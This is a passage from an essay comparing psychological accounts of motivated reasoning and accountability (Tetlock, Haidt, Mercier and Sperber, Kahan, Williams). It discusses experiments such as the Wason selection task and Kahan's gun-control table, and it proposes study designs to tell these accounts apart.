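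If Haidt is right, distracting people should make the reasons they give worse without changing their verdicts. Tetlock should expect distraction to change the verdicts of accountable people too, because the extra thought that accountability prompts takes time and attention. Haidt could be right about questions like incest, where nearly everyone has a gut feeling, and Tetlock about questions like how much a fingerprint proves, where few people do.

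Haidt (2012), in *The Righteous Mind*, draws a stronger conclusion from Tetlock's experiments. He uses Tetlock's distinction between exploratory thought, an even-handed look at several points of view, and confirmatory thought, a one-sided attempt to justify one of them. He argues that accountability increases exploratory thought only under conditions like those Lerner and Tetlock listed in 1999, and that these conditions almost never hold. Otherwise, he says, accountability only increases confirmatory thought.

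In Tetlock's 1989 experiment, accountability made thinking more one-sided only among people who had already stated an opinion. When people were uncommitted and knew their audience's views, they shifted towards those views instead. Tetlock calls preparing justifications "a central function of thought", which allows for other functions.

Haidt has better support for the claim that people want approval even from strangers. He describes an experiment in which the psychologist Mark Leary picked out students who insisted that other people's opinions didn't affect them. Each student talked about themselves into a microphone for five minutes. Every minute, a screen displayed a number from 1 to 7 that supposedly showed how much a listener in another room wanted to meet them. Leary had rigged the numbers, and when they fell, these students' self-esteem dropped almost as much as that of students who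 admitted to caring.

### Reasoning as a tool for argument

In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber define a trait's function as the effect that explains why it evolved and persisted. People can run on their feet, but the shape of the foot suits walking better, which is good evidence that walking is the foot's main function. They argue that reasoning may likewise help people make decisions alone, but its strengths and weaknesses fit argument better.

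Their explanation is that people depend on what others tell them but can't safely believe all of it. A speaker whom listeners don't trust can still persuade them by giving reasons, and listeners can protect themselves by checking those reasons. It follows that people should be biased when they produce arguments, because someone trying to persuade has little use for the other side's case. They should be fairly objective when they evaluate other people's arguments, provided they want the truth.

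The psychologist Peter Wason's selection task illustrates the difference. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show E, K, 4 and 7. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most choose E, often with 4. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel on the back of the 7 would break the rule, while nothing on the back of the 4 could. Only about 10 per cent get this right.

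They do much better when they want the rule to be false. Mercier and Sperber cite a 2002 study by Erica Dawson and colleagues in which the rule was a stereotype about a group. When the stereotype was unflattering and about the participants' own group, more than half solved the problem. In every other condition, fewer than 20 per cent did. So people can look for counterexamples, but rarely do when the claim suits them or they don't care about it.

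People also examine their own arguments less carefully than other people's. Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and colleagues (2016) had participants explain their answers to reasoning problems and then judge explanations presented as other people's, one of which was actually their own. Among those who didn't notice, more than half rejected the argument they had given a few minutes before, and they were more likely to reject it if their answer had been wrong.

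Mercier and Sperber cite Tetlock's 1989 experiment as evidence that accountability increases bolstering, which fits their theory. The preemptive self-criticism that Tetlock found in the same experiment fits less obviously, though they can treat looking for objections as a more laborious way of preparing to win an argument. Their 2017 book, *The Enigma of Reason*, gives justifying oneself to others as much weight as persuasion, which brings them closer to Tetlock.

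### Beliefs that keep a place in the group

Tetlock's intuitive politician adjusts to whoever will be asking the questions, whereas on the legal scholar Dan Kahan's account, people are loyal to a group even when none of its members is present. In *Misconceptions, Misinformation, and the Logic of Identity-Protective Cognition*, Kahan (2017) uses "identity-protective cognition" for the tendency to accept or dismiss evidence according to the beliefs that prevail in one's own group. This can be rational for each individual, because one voter's opinion about climate change has practically no effect on the climate, but a voter whose opinion the group rejects may lose friends.

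If this is right, being clever should not make people much less biased, since clever people are better at finding reasons to keep their group's beliefs. Kahan (2013), in *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection*, gave people a short test of whether they stop to check a tempting wrong answer. He then told some of them that people who accept climate change do better on the test, and told others that sceptics do. Participants rated the test a better measure of open-mindedness when they heard that their own side did better, and those with the highest scores showed this bias most strongly.

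In another experiment, Kahan and his colleagues gave about 1,100 Americans a table of results. In one version, 223 patients who used a skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 who did not use it got better and 21 got worse. More users than non-users got better, but the share who did was lower, at 75 per cent against 84 per cent. Other participants saw the same figures as results for cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns. People who were poor with numbers were 25 percentage points more likely to read the gun table correctly when the right answer suited their politics. The gap was 45 points for people who were good with numbers.

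The philosopher Daniel Williams extends this idea beyond politics in *Socially adaptive belief* (2021). He argues that people form some beliefs because they unconsciously expect others to reward them for it. In Cardiff University's *The Social Roots of Irrationality* (2022), he distinguishes such beliefs that are useful to spread, such as a flattering view of oneself or one's country, from those that signal something about the believer, such as loyalty or a willingness to conform.

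A sincere believer is usually more convincing than someone who keeps an accurate belief private and says whatever others want to hear. Nobody can see the private belief, but the pretender has to remember to keep up the act and may suffer badly if caught. Sincerely holding a false belief is also risky, because the person will act on it, so Williams's account works best for beliefs with few private consequences. A person can be wrong about the causes of crime for a lifetime with little personal harm, but not about which berries are poisonous.

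Williams (2022), in *The Marketplace of Rationalizations*, argues that people can believe only what they can find a rationalisation for, which is similar to Kunda's point about building a case. When many people want to believe the same thing, commentators can earn money and status by supplying the reasons. A partisan can therefore get from a newspaper the kind of account that Tetlock's participants had to prepare themselves.

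### Where the accounts differ

| Account | Where the pressure comes from | What it shapes | What people gain | When it should make them more accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetlock | An audience they expect or imagine | What they believe as well as what they say | Approval and respect | When they have taken no position and must answer to informed people whose views they don't know |
| Haidt | Evolved feelings, and the opinions of friends and allies | Judgements, through feelings; private reasoning mostly supplies the justification | Good relations and influence | When others prompt feelings that conflict |
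| Mercier and Sperber | Evolution, with a present argument bringing the skill into use | Arguments first, beliefs indirectly | Persuasion, and protection from misleading speakers | When they argue with people who disagree but also want the truth |
| Kahan | The group they identify with | Which evidence they accept, and so what they believe | Standing as a loyal member | When a question of fact is not a badge of any group |
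| Williams | Rewards and punishments from others, in a species that depends on them | Belief itself, mostly without awareness | Persuasion, and signals of good traits and loyalty | When a community rewards well-supported beliefs |

The evolutionary accounts can be compatible with Tetlock's. Natural selection may have favoured people who cared about their reputations, and their immediate audience may then determine how they protect those reputations. Tetlock and Kahan disagree more sharply. If a liberal student who has not yet stated an opinion expects to meet a conservative, Tetlock expects her to move to the right. If her loyalty to other liberals matters more, as Kahan's account suggests, she should keep her view or hold it more strongly.

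In 1989, participants expecting to talk with a conservative moved to the right, which supports Tetlock's account. But they moved less than participants expecting a liberal moved to the left. That would fit a liberal campus where people also disliked drifting away from their friends. The conversation was also a single meeting with a stranger. A student who had to defend the same opinion in front of her housemates might give different weight to pleasing her listeners and staying close to her friends.

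### An imagined critic or a real one

Tetlock differs from Mercier and Sperber on how to get people to reason well. For Tetlock, people reason best when they have to prepare for a critic whose views they don't know, and so must think of the objections themselves. Mercier and Sperber doubt that people are very good at this, and expect better reasoning when someone who actually disagrees raises the objections.

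The strongest evidence for them comes from groups solving problems with a provably correct answer. In a 1998 experiment by David Moshman and Molly Geil, 3 of 32 students who worked alone on the selection task solved it, compared with 15 of 20 groups of five or six. Mercier and Sperber give the rates as about 10 per cent and 80 per cent.

Groups might do better only because they are likelier to contain somebody who knows the answer. If 9 per cent of people can solve the problem alone, the chance that at least one member of a group of *n* can do so is

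1 − 0.91ⁿ

which is 38 per cent for a group of five and 43 per cent for a group of six. The groups succeeded 75 per cent of the time, so many of them must have worked out an answer that no member would have found alone.

Mercier and Sperber also consider whether group members simply defer to the cleverest one. In transcripts of the discussions, most people changed their minds only once somebody had convinced them that their first answer was wrong. In many experiments of this kind, members also solve the problems again alone after the discussion, so researchers can check that they understood the answer and aren't just going along with it. Cleverness would also be a poor guide, since general intelligence correlates only 0.33 with success on the task. Extra effort can't easily explain the gain either, because paying people for correct answers does little to improve their performance.

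These results also suggest a remedy for cases where accountability fails because people can't think of the right objection. A colleague can tell the grants committee member that a pilot study with twelve participants proves little. The member then only has to recognise a good objection, which is easier than inventing it.

The comparison is not quite fair to Tetlock, though. People in a discussion expect to justify their answers, so the groups had accountability as well as argument. Tetlock's experiment also measured how many perspectives people considered, not whether they were right. A direct test would give the selection task to four sets of people: some working alone and anonymously, some working alone but expecting to justify their answer to a stranger, some reading a written argument for a different answer, and some discussing it with a person who chose different cards. Mercier and Sperber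 should expect the largest gains in the last two. If people who only expected a stranger's questions did as well, imagining a critic, as Tetlock describes, would be enough to produce those gains.

Discussion also works less well when no answer is provably right. Mercier and Sperber accept that groups usually fall short of what their members could achieve, and that people who already agree tend to become more extreme by giving one another reasons. They blame the lack of disagreement. But Haidt expects argument to change little when both sides start with strong opposing feelings, as over abortion, and advises people to seek out partners they respect as wise and open-minded. If Kahan is right, an opponent from a rival group may make matters worse, because giving way would look disloyal.

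### Loyalty or different starting points

One objection to Kahan and Williams is that people in different groups may respond differently to the same evidence even if they have no wish to fit in, because they have heard different things and trust different sources. This objection mostly doesn't apply to Tetlock.

In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies of whether it deters murder, one finding that it does and one that it does not. The studies' methods were nearly identical, but each side thought the study that contradicted its view was much worse. Haidt, like Mercier and Sperber, treats this as biased reasoning.

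Some of it could be sensible. Suppose, using invented figures, that everyone thinks a study has a 60 per cent chance of being sound. A sound study always finds the truth, and an unsound one is equally likely to find either result. The table shows what two people should conclude from one study that finds deterrence.

| | Belief in deterrence before | Chance that the study is sound, after reading it | Belief in deterrence after |
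|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter | 90% | 73% | 97% |
| Opponent | 10% | 23% | 31% |

Two people with opposing beliefs can disagree sharply about the quality of the same study even if neither has any loyalty to protect, because a surprising result is a reason to suspect the method. But the person whose view the study contradicts should still become less sure of it, and after reading one study on each side, both people should end up where they began. Participants in the 1979 study instead reported that their views had hardened. That is harder to explain by prior belief, although people's reports of how much their opinions have changed may not be very reliable.

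Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand made a similar objection in 2020 to the standard experiments on political reasoning. Experimenters can randomly assign the information people see but not their politics, and people with different politics also hold different beliefs about the facts. Someone who thinks climate sceptics are closed-minded has a reason to doubt a test that scores sceptics as more open-minded. The gun table has a similar problem. People who are good with numbers may check their arithmetic only when a result surprises them, which would produce the 45-point gap even if they gave no thought to what their friends believe.

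Kahan's defenders can ask where the different starting beliefs came from. Whether gun bans reduce crime is unrelated to whether the planet is warming, yet Americans' answers to the two questions tend to go together. Group loyalty explains this well, but so does reading the same newspapers. Williams points out that people cling to such beliefs and shun those who challenge them, which is unusual for an honest mistake. This is good evidence of social pressure, but it does not establish that the pressure is why most members hold the belief, since a community may also punish dissent from something its members believe for other reasons.

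Kahan's most distinctive finding, that skilled reasoners were the most partisan, has not held up well. Michael Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no link between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large, representative American sample. In 2025 Stagnaro and Eran Amsalem randomly assigned some of 1,011 people to receive a large set of facts for and against gun control, with a modest payment for learning them. People learned facts on both sides, and their opinions became more moderate, an effect that lasted at least a month. A defender might reply that people will put loyalty aside when paid to study, but that would concede that a small payment and a credible list of facts can overcome identity-protective cognition.

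Tetlock avoids the problem of prior beliefs by randomly assigning the audience. In 1989, the participants who expected to talk with a liberal had, on average, similar histories and trusted similar newspapers to those who expected a conservative, so their different opinions must have come from the audience. However, he observed a small shift before a single conversation, whereas Kahan wants to explain disagreements that last for decades.

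Researchers could combine the two designs by telling people whether nobody, members of their own party or members of the other party will see their answer, and then giving them the gun table. If loyalty distorts how people read the figures, they should misread them most when their own party will see the answer, whereas if prior beliefs are responsible, the audience should make little difference. A large difference would be hard to explain without loyalty, but a small one would not rule it out, because people who answer in private may still imagine what their friends would say.
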